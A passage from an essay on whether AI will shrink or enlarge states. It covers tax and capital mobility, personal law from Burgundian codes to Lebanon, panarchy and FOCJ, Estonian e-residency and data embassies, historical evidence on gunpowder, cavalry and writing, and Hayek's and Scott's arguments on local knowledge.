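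The taxi example supports only part of this. New York still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 it capped the number of new vehicles and set a minimum rate of pay. The city was slow, but it recovered some control. Uber also operates in thousands of cities under one set of company rules, so the platform that displaced local regulators was much larger than they were. Private provision of public services may therefore produce a few giant providers instead of many small jurisdictions.

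Hammond's future also has very few sovereign individuals. He points out that private companies don't have to respect people's rights in the way governments do, citing airports, which search everyone, and casinos that track how much guests drink. Residents of his company towns are safe and well served, but they pass through identity checks to get home and seldom travel between cities. Location matters more to them than to people today. His story ends with engineers in a private free city switching on a superintelligent system that nobody has the power to stop, which is the kind of danger that leads Bostrom towards global authority.

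Governments can choose to adapt, as Hammond hopes they will, but they can also choose to weaken themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025 because of decisions by an elected government, rather than because of encryption or AI accountants.

### Which steps AI changes

AI strengthens the claim that wealth will come from work people can do anywhere. Hammond imagines three people running a company worth billions with teams of AI systems, and such a company could move much more easily than one with thousands of employees. But the AI systems run in data centres, which need land, expensive chips and a large supply of electricity. By Davidson and Rees-Mogg's own reasoning, a government can tax data centres, like steel mills before them, because their owners cannot move them.

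AI most weakens the step in this argument that depends on hiding wealth. Tax authorities already hold more bank reports, payment records and property registers than their staff can read. AI makes it easy to compare these records and notice when someone's spending doesn't match their declared income, without breaking any encryption. The same tools will help the rich design more complicated arrangements, but those will have to withstand scrutiny by tax authorities that can use AI to read all the records they hold.

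The effect on tax revenue is harder to predict. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay 40 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive the other 40 percent and pay 25 percent of it. Revenue is then 34 percent of national income. If AI cut the workers' share to 20 percent and tax rates stayed the same, revenue would fall to 28 percent, a drop of less than a fifth. Revenue would halve, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, only if competition between governments also pushed the tax rate on capital down to about 11 percent. That is possible, since capital moves more easily than workers do. But if AI also doubled national income, a government that collected half its former share of that income would have as much money as before.

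The final step, in which states shrink into competing sellers of protection, depends on large-scale violence bringing smaller returns than it used to. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought computers guaranteed this, because one brilliant programmer with "digital servants" might match a nation state in a cyberwar. AI gives small groups such servants, but whoever owns the most computing power gets far more of them. If that means large-scale violence again brings the greatest returns, their own method predicts larger states.

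## Law and citizenship that follow the person instead of the territory

Davidson and Rees-Mogg hoped that money would escape state control. A less drastic idea is to keep governments but let two neighbours live under different ones. Today each state normally claims authority over everyone inside its borders, and Krisch (2020), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, observes that territory remains the guiding principle of international law on jurisdiction, even though the law's main categories have changed a great deal. But for centuries, much of Europe and the Middle East used personal law, which applies to people according to the group they belong to rather than where they are.

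### How personal law worked

The Germanic kings who took over Rome's western provinces ruled Romans as well as their own peoples, and often let each group keep its own law. Around 500, the Burgundian kings had one code for Burgundians and another for Romans. Under a seventh-century code of the Ripuarian Franks, who lived along the Rhine, a Burgundian summoned to court there was judged by the law of their birthplace. Archbishop Agobard of Lyon complained to the emperor in about 817 that five people might walk or sit together and no two of them share the same law.

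Courts therefore needed rules for mixed cases. The defendant's own law commonly governed how a defendant could answer a charge, while the victim's origin could set the compensation. A Ripuarian who killed a Frank from elsewhere owed 200 gold coins, but only 160 for a Burgundian and 100 for a Roman. In Italy, people later declared in contracts and lawsuits which law they lived by. The king's local official usually presided whichever law applied, so enforcement was still territorial.

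The Ottoman Empire let recognised religious communities, which historians call millets, run their own courts for marriage, divorce and some inheritance. The largest were the Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities. A dispute between a Christian and a Muslim went to an Islamic court, where the judge would not normally accept a Christian's testimony against a Muslim. Christians and Jews could also take disputes among themselves to Islamic courts, and some women did so because Islamic law gave them a larger share of an inheritance. The system had a clear rule for mixed cases because it ranked one community above the others.

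Under treaties known as capitulations, European consuls in the empire judged their own nationals, and anyone with a claim against a European had to sue in the defendant's consular court. Nineteenth-century Egypt had about 17 of these courts. Someone with a claim against a French, an Italian and a British business partner had to bring three cases, which could end in incompatible judgments. An appeal in the French case went to Aix-en-Provence. In 1876 Egypt opened Mixed Courts, where foreign and Egyptian judges applied a common code to disputes between people of different nationalities. European governments came to accept these courts even though they had benefited from separate laws.

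### Two modern versions

Estonia's 1925 law on cultural autonomy let a minority of at least 3,000 people elect a council to run its schools and cultural institutions and to tax its members. People joined by registering, wherever in Estonia they lived. The German and Jewish minorities both set up councils, which lasted until the Soviet occupation in 1940. Many Russians and Swedes lived in compact areas and could rely on ordinary local government instead. Criminal law, policing and defence stayed with the state, so this self-government was much narrower than the word "autonomy" might suggest.

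Lebanon still uses personal law for families. It has eighteen recognised religious communities and fifteen personal-status laws, and religious courts decide most cases about marriage, divorce and custody. When a husband and wife come from different communities, the authority that married them generally keeps jurisdiction. The highest civil court settles conflicts between courts, and state officials enforce the judgments. Couples who want a civil marriage often fly to Cyprus, because Lebanon recognises civil marriages performed abroad but doesn't perform them itself. Human Rights Watch found in 2015 that the religious laws discriminated against women in every community it studied. Fifteen laws give people little choice if they get their law from their parents and can leave it only by converting or going abroad.

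### Subscribing to a government

The Belgian writer Paul-Émile de Puydt, in *Panarchy* (1860), wanted people to choose their own government. Every town would have a "Bureau of Political Membership", where adults would fill in a form saying whether they wanted a monarchy, a republic or something else. They would obey that government's laws and pay its taxes, even if their neighbours had chosen another. Anyone dissatisfied could switch for a small fee after a minimum term, perhaps a year. He compared this to religion, since churches that had once fought wars now shared the same towns in peace.

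De Puydt foresaw that a group too small to pay for its ideal government would have to join an existing one until it found more members. Ten or twenty governments would also need ten or twenty sets of officials, but he expected competition to make governments cheap and to ruin the ones nobody needed. In terms of the line model, nobody would have to live far from a government they liked, but each government would still cost k. He proposed a common authority, like the American federal government, for interests that everyone in a district shared.

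The comparison between governments and churches is weaker than it looks. Churches can share a town partly because one person's worship has little effect on the neighbours, and partly because a state stops the churches from using force. De Puydt expected his governments to need hardly any police, and soldiers only for parades.

In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe*, the Swiss economists Frey and Eichenberger propose dividing government by task into functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions, or FOCJ. One might run schools and another hospitals, each over whatever area suited its task, and several school jurisdictions could operate in the same town. Each would be a government with elected leaders, referendums and the power to tax.

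Frey (2009), in *A New Concept of European Federalism*, describes two forms of membership. In one, a whole municipality joins, and a resident can leave only by moving. In the other, individuals choose for themselves, much as people in some countries must have health insurance but can pick the insurer. Someone could then change school authorities without moving, which removes most of the moving costs that limit competition in Tiebout's model. Existing members could still charge newcomers to join.

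Switzerland already has something similar. When Frey wrote, it had 2,940 ordinary municipalities and roughly 5,000 special-purpose ones, including school communes with their own taxes. Residents could also choose whether to belong to the Protestant or the Catholic church commune, and members had to pay its tax. Frey also cites research by Stephen Mehay, which found that independent, democratic special districts in the United States were significantly more efficient than dependent ones. These examples are decent evidence for single-purpose governments, but much weaker evidence for letting individuals choose among them, because most of these bodies serve everyone in a particular area.

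As with competing towns, redistribution could drive the rich away. Where redistribution requires compulsion, Frey would assign it to a higher level of government or to a specialised national or European body. That may work, but only if the rich can't opt out of that government or body.

### An accident under two laws

Suppose Ana and Ben live on the same street but subscribe to different governments. Ben's car hits Ana's bicycle, and she loses $100,000 in medical bills and earnings. Under Ana's law, a driver must pay a cyclist's whole loss. Under Ben's law, each person pays in proportion to their fault, and Ben was 40 percent to blame. He therefore owes $100,000 under her law and $40,000 under his own.

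When an accident involves people from different countries, courts in the European Union generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, unless both people live in the same other country. De Puydt thought that subscribers to different governments could follow the principles that peaceful neighbouring states use. But for an accident between such subscribers, those principles would require the law of the place, and a place where people subscribe to different governments has no single law.

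The two governments could agree on another rule. Applying the defendant's law would give drivers a reason to join whichever government made them pay least, while applying the victim's law would give cyclists a reason to join whichever awarded victims the most. If the chance of such an accident is one in 1,000 each year, Ben's expected bill is $40 a year under the defendant's law and $100 under the victim's. The governments might split the difference and require insurance so that Ana got her $70,000. If they couldn't agree, somebody with authority over both would have to decide.

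The same street shows which other functions could follow the person:

| Function | Can it follow the person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, schooling and company registration | Largely | Most effects fall on people who chose the system, though children and creditors need protection |
| Accident compensation | Yes, with an agreement | Mixed cases need a common rule |
| Traffic rules | No | Ana and Ben must agree on which side of the road to use |
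| Policing | Hardly | An officer must be able to stop a dangerous driver without first checking a membership list |
| Court of last resort | No | Two final courts could give opposite orders about the same money |
| Pollution control | No | Neighbours breathe the same air |
| Defence | No | An army that defends the street also protects residents who don't pay for it |

Private contracts can move some of these boundaries. Stringham (2006), in *Overlapping Jurisdictions, Proprietary Communities, and Competition in the Realm of Law*, addresses the classical liberal objection that competing law enforcers cannot work. He describes a compromise in which each region has one enforcement agency, run by an owner who polices the property for profit. People would compare communities before moving in, but they could not choose their police separately from their address. In June 2026, Max Borders revived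 de Puydt's idea as "subscription government". According to *Nodes Digest #19* by nsnodes, Borders's essay also has difficulty with courts, policing, defence and conflicts between people with different providers.

Frey has a better answer for pollution and defence. He proposes jurisdictions as large as the problems they address, and suggests the one for defence might cover all of Europe. But a factory owner would gladly stay out of a voluntary pollution authority, so everyone in the area would have to belong, and membership would again depend on territory. Frey's scheme and de Puydt's common authority are therefore both close to a federation, with more personal choice in services where choice does little harm to others.

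### E-residents, data embassies and a state without land

Estonia sells access to part of its legal system. Since 2014, foreigners have been able to apply for e-residency, a government-issued digital identity that lets them set up and run an Estonian company from abroad. The programme's official figures, updated in September 2026, show more than 144,000 e-residents and 44,000 companies. According to the programme, e-residents founded 5,556 companies in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024. Liang (2026) reports in *Estonia’s e‑Residency programme sees record growth in business creation* that they have founded more than 4,200 so far in 2026.

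Estonian e-residency has a modest legal effect, far short of the recognised statehood that network states seek. According to e-Residency's *Understanding your responsibilities as an e-resident of Estonia*, the status does not give a person citizenship or the right to enter or live in Estonia, and it does not change where they owe tax. Other countries can also tax an e-resident's Estonian company. If the company's managers are abroad, it must appoint a licensed contact person in Estonia to receive legal documents.

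Estonia's e-residency programme does make money for the country. It brought in €125 million in 2025, according to ERR News' *Estonian e-residency program brought in €125 million in 2025*, but Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-Residency posts record revenues* reports that the gain was concentrated and partly due to timing. The Baltic Times' *E-residents of Estonia contributed twice the expected revenue to the state* reports that about €29 million arrived in January and February, when a tax rise led to unusually large dividends. That was over 40 percent of the total for the first half of the year. Estonian World also mentions an early hope of 10 million e-residents. The programme has reached about 1.4 percent of that number.

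Estonia was also the first country to set up a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under another's law. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted a copy of its essential registers somewhere safe, and in 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg that protects the data centre there much like an embassy building. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Bahrain instead passed a law that lets foreign law apply to data in approved cloud centres.

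Saudi Arabia proposed to extend this to commercial computing in its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025. Clyde &amp; Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve only a foreign government, under that government's law. In an extended hub, a company could serve its own customers under the law of a country that had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, which would need no such agreement, a Saudi provider would host customers' content under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved.

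Despite its name, the draft doesn't regulate AI systems. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that it has not become law, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. Even if it passed, foreign law would apply only as long as the host allowed it. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the Saudi Council of Ministers could end a hub agreement to protect national security and sovereignty. The hub would then keep its privileges for an agreed period or up to 120 days. During that time a foreign state could take its data home, but the building and the power supply would stay in Saudi Arabia.

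Tuvalu's plans are more ambitious, because rising seas may leave it without habitable land. In 2022 it announced that it would become a digital nation, with a virtual copy of its islands and online government services for citizens living abroad. A 2023 change to its constitution declares that the state is permanent even if it loses its physical territory. Australia recognised, in a treaty that took effect in 2024, that rising seas would not end Tuvalu's statehood. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that a state which loses one of its constituent elements does not necessarily cease to exist.

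These decisions help Tuvalu keep its legal status and perhaps its fishing rights, but they don't give its citizens anywhere to live. The Australian treaty offers visas to 280 of them each year, and families that include more than four-fifths of the population entered the first ballot in 2025. Those who move will live under Australian law and rely on Australian police. Tuvalu also agreed to seek Australia's consent before making security arrangements with other countries, so its continued statehood depends on the protection of a state with land.

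### AI advisers and arbitrators

Overlapping laws are burdensome partly because people have to understand them. Frey suggested that a public or private advisory service could help citizens who found it hard to choose among many jurisdictions. An AI adviser could do this cheaply, and could warn Ben, before he drove, that a collision with Ana might cost him $100,000. AI could also compare two legal codes and predict how a court would rule. Someone would still have to check whose interests the adviser served, especially if a government supplied it to recruit members.

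There is little direct evidence that AI has made overlapping laws easier to live under. The closest example is in private arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the decision before issuing it. This may make a ruling cheaper, but the winner may still need an ordinary court to collect the money. Strangers in an accident also usually have no contract that settles in advance who will decide their dispute.

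AI would help less with agreements between governments. Twenty governments form 190 pairs, and each pair would need rules for mixed cases unless all twenty accepted a common code. AI could help draft those rules, but a government whose members were mostly drivers would still have a reason to reject the rule Ana wanted.

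## What earlier technologies did to the size of states

Many historians and economists agree with Davidson and Rees-Mogg that gunpowder created large states, and researchers have now mapped enough old borders to test the claim. If weapons, writing and railways had all made states larger, or all made them smaller, that would be some reason to expect AI to do the same.

### Gunpowder and the smallest viable state

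The economic historian Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that new ways of fighting raised the smallest size at which a state could survive. A medieval lord in a stone castle could often hold out until the king's army ran short of food or money. In the fifteenth century, siege guns began to knock castles down. Defence now required artillery, new fortifications and paid soldiers, which were expensive even for a small territory. Successful rulers raised the money, and Bean cites an estimate that the Spanish royal treasury's income rose from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504.

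Suppose that defence costs 100,000 gold coins a year and a state can raise 2 coins from each household. It then needs at least 50,000 households, or 100,000 if artillery doubles the cost. But a trading city that can raise 8 coins per household needs only 25,000 households even after the doubling. Bean's argument is therefore much stronger for poor states than for rich ones.

The sociologist Charles Tilly turned the argument into a cycle, which he summed up as "War made the state, and the state made war". Rulers who wanted to fight had to collect more tax, which required more officials. A state with more money and officials could conquer its neighbours and use their resources in the next war, while states that lost territory became easier to conquer. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Sweden, which took so much from the German lands it conquered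 in the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. In an earlier book, he put the 1500 figure at about 500. In 1500, Europe had many half-independent towns and lordships, and it is unclear which of them to count as states.

### How small states survived

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson mapped European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. This definition includes many small members of the Holy Roman Empire. The table combines his results with measurements that Cederman and colleagues made from his maps.

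| Measure | Earlier value | Value in 1790 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 263 in 1490 | 215 |
| Mean area | 33,000 km² in 1400 | 71,000 km² |
| Median area | about 15,000 km² in 1100 | about 290 km² |
| Chance that two random places are in the same state | 9 percent in 1490 | 23 percent |

The mean rose because a few states grew very large. The median state in 1790 was slightly smaller than Malta. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. Bean's argument implies that gunpowder reversed this advantage, but Abramson finds no significant change in any period. The test is somewhat imprecise, because historians date the "military revolution" anywhere from the fourteenth century to the early eighteenth.

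Small states survived partly because they could buy protection. Before the mass conscription of the French Revolution, anyone with enough money could hire an army. In the fourteenth century, the Della Scala family, who ruled Verona, collected twice as much tax as the English crown. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent higher than France's. City-states also learned to borrow earlier than kings did, and could borrow more easily.

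Other small states relied on mountains or on allies. Alliances kept small states alive, but, as confederations usually do, they struggled to make joint decisions and to enforce them on members. The Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385. Three years later it lost a battle to a smaller army, partly because some forty town representatives had to agree on each manoeuvre. The Hanseatic League of northern trading towns could do little to a member that refused to pay except expel it.

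Abramson thinks towns explain the size of European states better than weapons do. Small states multiplied where trade revived, from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large ones formed in the less commercial areas around them. Because independence might itself have helped towns grow, Abramson looks at climate changes that made some places better for growing wheat, and so able to feed more townspeople. Where these changes encouraged towns, political authority became more fragmented. But outside this urban belt, the average state began to grow in the early sixteenth century, about when Bean would have expected, so gunpowder may have enlarged states mainly where there were no rich towns to prevent it.

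Cederman and colleagues reply that the typical state is the wrong thing to measure. Their index squares each state's share of the total territory and adds up the results, which gives the chance that two random places are in the same state. This index can rise while the typical state shrinks, as roughly happened in Europe. If ten states each hold a tenth of a continent, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one state then conquers four others and the remaining five split into fifty, each with 1 percent of the land, the typical state is only a tenth as large as before, but the index rises to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01², or 0.255.

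They also matched the borders to 346 wars between states. States that had spent at least a quarter of the time since 1490 at war were much larger than more peaceful ones. Prussia grew mainly by conquest, while France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. This supports Tilly, though the team admits that such historical data can't cleanly establish cause and effect. Large states may also fight more often because they have more neighbours and more soldiers. Other scholars put more weight on royal marriages and the custom of leaving a kingdom to a single heir.

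Abramson's data stop in 1790, just before Napoleon's wars destroyed most of the tiny German states. Fewer than 40 German states were left by 1815. Many of the small states had survived three centuries of artillery, then disappeared in about fifteen years once mass armies and the collapse of the Holy Roman Empire removed their protection. Their survival until 1790 is therefore weak evidence that small states could survive a later change in warfare.

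The same military technology also had different effects in different countries. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) argue that war's effect on a state depended on how much war cost and how politically fragmented the country already was. Their model is meant to explain why the European powers diverged in state capacity as war became more expensive.

### Cavalry, iron and farming

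Europe's history could be unusual, so other researchers have used Seshat, a database of past societies from around the world. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues analysed its records of 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BC to AD 1900. They measured each society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government. They then tested whether 17 possible causes in one century predicted these measures in the next, trying more than 100,000 combinations.

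Warfare and agriculture were the best predictors of a society's size. The strongest single predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. The arrival of both roughly doubled a society's predicted size in the following century (an increase of 0.32 on a scale where one unit means a tenfold increase). The productivity of farming and the time since its adoption also helped predict size. Models that replaced warfare with public works, markets or information systems fitted the data much worse.

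Turchin and colleagues describe several jumps in the size of the largest empires. States of more than 100,000 square kilometres first appeared after bronze weapons spread. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of up to about 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. The maximum then stayed near that level for almost two thousand years. Gunpowder raised it again, after a similar delay, through Europe's colonial empires. Cederman's team mapped only territory within Europe, so its figures leave out this overseas growth.

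New weapons could enlarge states much faster when they arrived ready-made. Several rival chiefdoms ruled Hawaii when James Cook landed there in 1778. Within about three decades, Kamehameha I had used Western arms to unite the islands under one government.

*Rise of the war machines*, another Seshat study, finds that military technology depended on the world's population, links between regions, ironworking and horse riding, while the size of individual states made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that large states invented better weapons because they were large. The spread of military technology was also important in an earlier simulation of Africa and Eurasia, *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). The full model explained 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared, compared with 16 percent for a version that left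 out this spread.

The 2022 study measures the intensity of warfare partly by the variety of weapons and armour a society had, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better weapons from that of dangerous neighbours. The difference matters for predicting what a new weapon would do. If dangerous neighbours made societies build large and effective states, a weapon that ended all rivalry would remove the pressure to do so.

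### Writing and money

An earlier study of Seshat data, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020), gives information a larger role. It condenses 51 facts about each of 285 societies in 30 regions into nine scores, then finds which scores tend to change together. Nearly all the scores rise together as societies develop, and this shared trend accounts for 77 percent of the variation. The next largest pattern, which accounts for 6 percent, separates writing, texts and money from population and territory.

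Small societies mostly grew in population and territory while their records stayed simple. Past a certain size, which researchers call the Scale Threshold, writing and money improved faster than size increased. After a later Information Threshold, societies again grew mainly in size. In *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022), the example societies near the Scale Threshold had a median population of about 23,000, and those near the Information Threshold about 87,000.

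They explain the order by the cost of writing. A small society can rely on memory and custom, and would gain little from paying for scribes, schools and archives. A larger one needs them more and can afford them. Writing therefore becomes worthwhile as a society grows, and then allows it to grow further.

The Americas partly fit this explanation. Only one of the six American regions in the sample crossed the Information Threshold. It belonged to the Incas, who kept records on knotted cords. Shin and colleagues suspect that most American societies stayed too small to need writing because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads.

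This evidence is suggestive at best. The team identified the thresholds mainly by looking at graphs, and the apparent convergence of large societies might be due to the limits of what Seshat records. Turchin and colleagues found that information systems had only weak and statistically unreliable effects on later development. Both results could be right if writing removes an obstacle to growth without making states expand. A society with no reason to conquer its neighbours wouldn't grow just because it had good records. And a test that averaged over all stages of development would tend to miss an obstacle that mattered at only one.

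*Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how institutions hold large societies together. As farming becomes more intensive, people live closer together and deal with more strangers, so they need rules in place of personal knowledge of one another. The model predicts that territory grows in proportion to population to the power 5/6, and social complexity in proportion to population to the power 1/6. A society with 64 times as many people as another should therefore have 32 times as much land, twice the population density and twice the social complexity. Data on hundreds of past societies support the predictions.

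This relationship was found among pre-industrial societies and may not hold at the size of a world state. If it did, a world state would need to be only about a third more complex than India, because the world has about 5.6 times as many people and 5.6 to the power 1/6 is about 1.33. The relationship also describes societies that stayed together, and doesn't show that adding offices or laws would hold a larger one together.

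The exact numbers aren't settled either. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found that each extra level of hierarchy goes with four times the population and twice the territory, which implies an exponent of 1/2 for territory, well below 5/6. The studies are also less independent of one another than you might expect from their number. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, found that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity used the Seshat database.

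### Railways and the telegraph

Industrial technology changed communication much faster than writing had. Its effects on trade are the easiest to measure. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the time for news to cross the ocean from about ten days to one. Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) finds that the gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by about a third as a result. Dave Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) finds that the arrival of a railway raised real farming income in a typical Indian district by about 16 percent.

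Railways also made government more effective. *Railroads and Reform*, by Alexandra Cermeño, Kerstin Enflo and Johannes Lindvall, studies Swedish schools in the nineteenth century. Where national inspectors could arrive by train, more children attended permanent public schools and took subjects such as history and geography, which the government used to build a national identity. Local and religious authorities kept more control in places the inspectors could not easily reach. In terms of the line model, the railway reduced the disadvantage of living far from the capital, partly by changing what children in distant places learned to want.

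But citizens and rebels could use the trains too. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, by Yannick Pengl, Carl Müller-Crepon and colleagues, finds that railways on average increased separatist activity and secession in Europe between 1816 and 1945. Railways connected members of an ethnic minority to one another as well as to the capital. The increase in separatism was largest in poorer countries with weak governments. Railways could help a minority organise against a weak empire, even though they had helped Sweden's more capable government reach its people.

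Railways had a clearer effect on war. Armies had previously carried their supplies or taken food from the land they crossed, which limited how many soldiers could stay together. Trains could supply much larger forces. This favoured states with many people to conscript and weakened the advantage of a rich city that could hire a good army.

The telegraph let London send orders to India in hours instead of weeks, which probably made governors less independent. It did not prevent the British Empire from breaking up. Nationalists also used modern communications, and better information did not make Indians want British rule.

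### Why countries grew and then shrank

Transport and communication have become cheaper almost continuously since the early nineteenth century, but countries have not kept growing. In *The Incredible Shrinking State* (2004), David Lake and Angela O'Mahony describe how the average state grew in the nineteenth century and shrank in the twentieth. Gancia and colleagues find the same pattern in the average land area of recognised countries since 1830, and the empires they measured also expanded and then collapsed.

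Their theory, in which countries first merge to remove costly borders and later form unions instead, explains how technology could make states either larger or smaller. Removing a border is worth roughly the share of goods that can be traded over long distances, multiplied by the fraction of their value lost when they cross it. If that loss is 10 percent, removing the border is worth 1 percent of income when 10 percent of goods can be traded over long distances, and 8 percent when 80 percent can. Borders therefore become more costly as technology increases the share of goods that can be traded this way.

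An economic union removes this cost without a merger, but it requires a second level of government. If that second level costs 3 percent of income, a union is worth having only in the second case. In a version of the model with war, great powers build empires between these two stages, and the empires collapse once a union makes them unnecessary.

The period between the world wars fits this theory better than it fits the simpler model of Alesina and colleagues. Trade collapsed, which in their model should have favoured larger countries, but the number of states rose from 54 in 1914 to 76 in 1949. But defeat in war explains the increase more directly, because it broke up the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. Gancia and colleagues also designed their theory to explain two waves of globalisation, so fitting both is only weak evidence for it.

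### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI could make the largest powers much stronger while also making it cheaper to run a tiny country. Dominant states and very small ones can flourish at the same time, as they did in Europe between 1490 and 1790. An increase in the number of countries after transformative AI would therefore not mean that power had become more dispersed. A better measure would be the share of the world's military force and computing power that the largest states controlled.

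The long delays in the historical record may not apply to AI. Cavalry and gunpowder took three or four centuries to produce their largest empires, which gave rivals time to copy weapons, build better walls and form alliances. If AI developed much faster, Hawaii after 1778 could be a better guide than Europe after 1490. How much time rivals would have depends on how easily they could copy the technology, and the historical cases differ on this.

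There is also no historical case of a state that could do without most of its people. States needed soldiers to use gunpowder, scribes to use writing, drivers and mechanics to run railways, and taxpayers to fund all of these. Rulers often had to offer these people something in return. Transformative AI might let a state grow more powerful without a larger or more cooperative population, and the relationship that Sandeford and colleagues found between population and institutions could then no longer hold.

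Riker's theory of federations already cast doubt on a union with no outsiders, and Turchin and colleagues' findings about warfare extend that doubt to any world state. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points out that past societies have also shrunk when they failed to develop institutions for governing larger areas. Better technology might help a world government avoid this, but the historical data contain no example of a state that had to stay together without any outside enemy.

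## Whether AI removes the information limits on governing a planet

Past societies seem to have needed writing to grow beyond a certain size, and AI might remove the next obstacle to growth. Governments need to know a great deal about the people and places they rule, and many economists have thought that no single authority could know enough to direct a whole society well. If AI makes that possible, one of the main practical objections to a powerful world government becomes much weaker.

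### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But he thought an economy also depends largely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics cannot give a central government this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Circumstances also change every day. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

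That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices supply that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes what governments lose when they simplify. Early states knew very little about their subjects, so they introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott says this made societies "legible", or easy to read from the centre. He compares the results to abridged maps, which show only what interests an official. Officials can also force a society to fit their simplified picture of it.

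Scott's best example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to measure woods by the timber they could yield. They then replaced mixed forests with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines at once, but the first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. In later generations, production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

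AI should make some of this simplification unnecessary. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott explains that local names for people and places work well for locals, while states need standard names that an outside official can follow. An AI system could learn the local names. The foresters' records were crude, but their deeper problem was that nobody understood what the old forest did for the soil, and the damage took about a century to become clear. AI might have suggested the right hypothesis sooner, but testing it would still have meant waiting for the trees to grow.

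Scott also thinks that the worst disasters of state planning, such as Soviet collectivisation, happen only when four conditions combine: a legible society, extreme confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist. AI would reduce the errors from crude maps, but it would also make society far more legible, and it would not by itself prevent the other three conditions.

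Being hard for a central government to read doesn't always help local people, either, because a weak centre can leave them unprotected from a local strongman. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound, gives the example of Flavius Apion, a landlord in sixth-century Egypt whose armed men beat up tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian wanted to stop such violence but could not, because Apion also headed his bureaucracy.

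### Headquarters and its managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that transformative AI undermines Hayek's conclusion. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Everyone makes efforts that no contract can fully specify. For example, a manager might spend months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

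The parties then bargain over the earnings, and each gets more if they could do well without the others. Ownership therefore affects effort. A manager who owns her café can keep trading if talks with head office fail, so she has a good reason to learn about her customers. She has less reason to if head office owns the café, because she couldn't keep trading there without a deal.

Two numbers describe the trade-off. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times as much an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters directs all the cafés together, so a λ of 1.5 means 50 percent more. Local autonomy, α, is the share, from 0 to 1, of the value of her effort that a manager could get without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

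This assumes that headquarters can get the local knowledge it needs. If the managers cannot pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing from owning the cafés, and the managers lose their fallback. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek thought.

AI changes the result in two ways. It makes local knowledge transferable, because software can learn a shop's customers from its sales records and a skilled worker's methods from recordings of the work. It also raises the amount of information headquarters can process. Suppose there are N managers, all alike, and headquarters can keep track of only K of their cafés. Central ownership is better if

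λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The factor N/K appears because headquarters gets the coordination gain only from cafés it can keep track of. With 200 managers and an α of 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2, and the threshold depends almost entirely on K:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.2 |

When headquarters can follow only 20 of the 200 cafés, coordination has to make effort 12 times as productive before central ownership is sure to be better. When it can follow all 200, coordination has to make effort only about 20 percent more productive.

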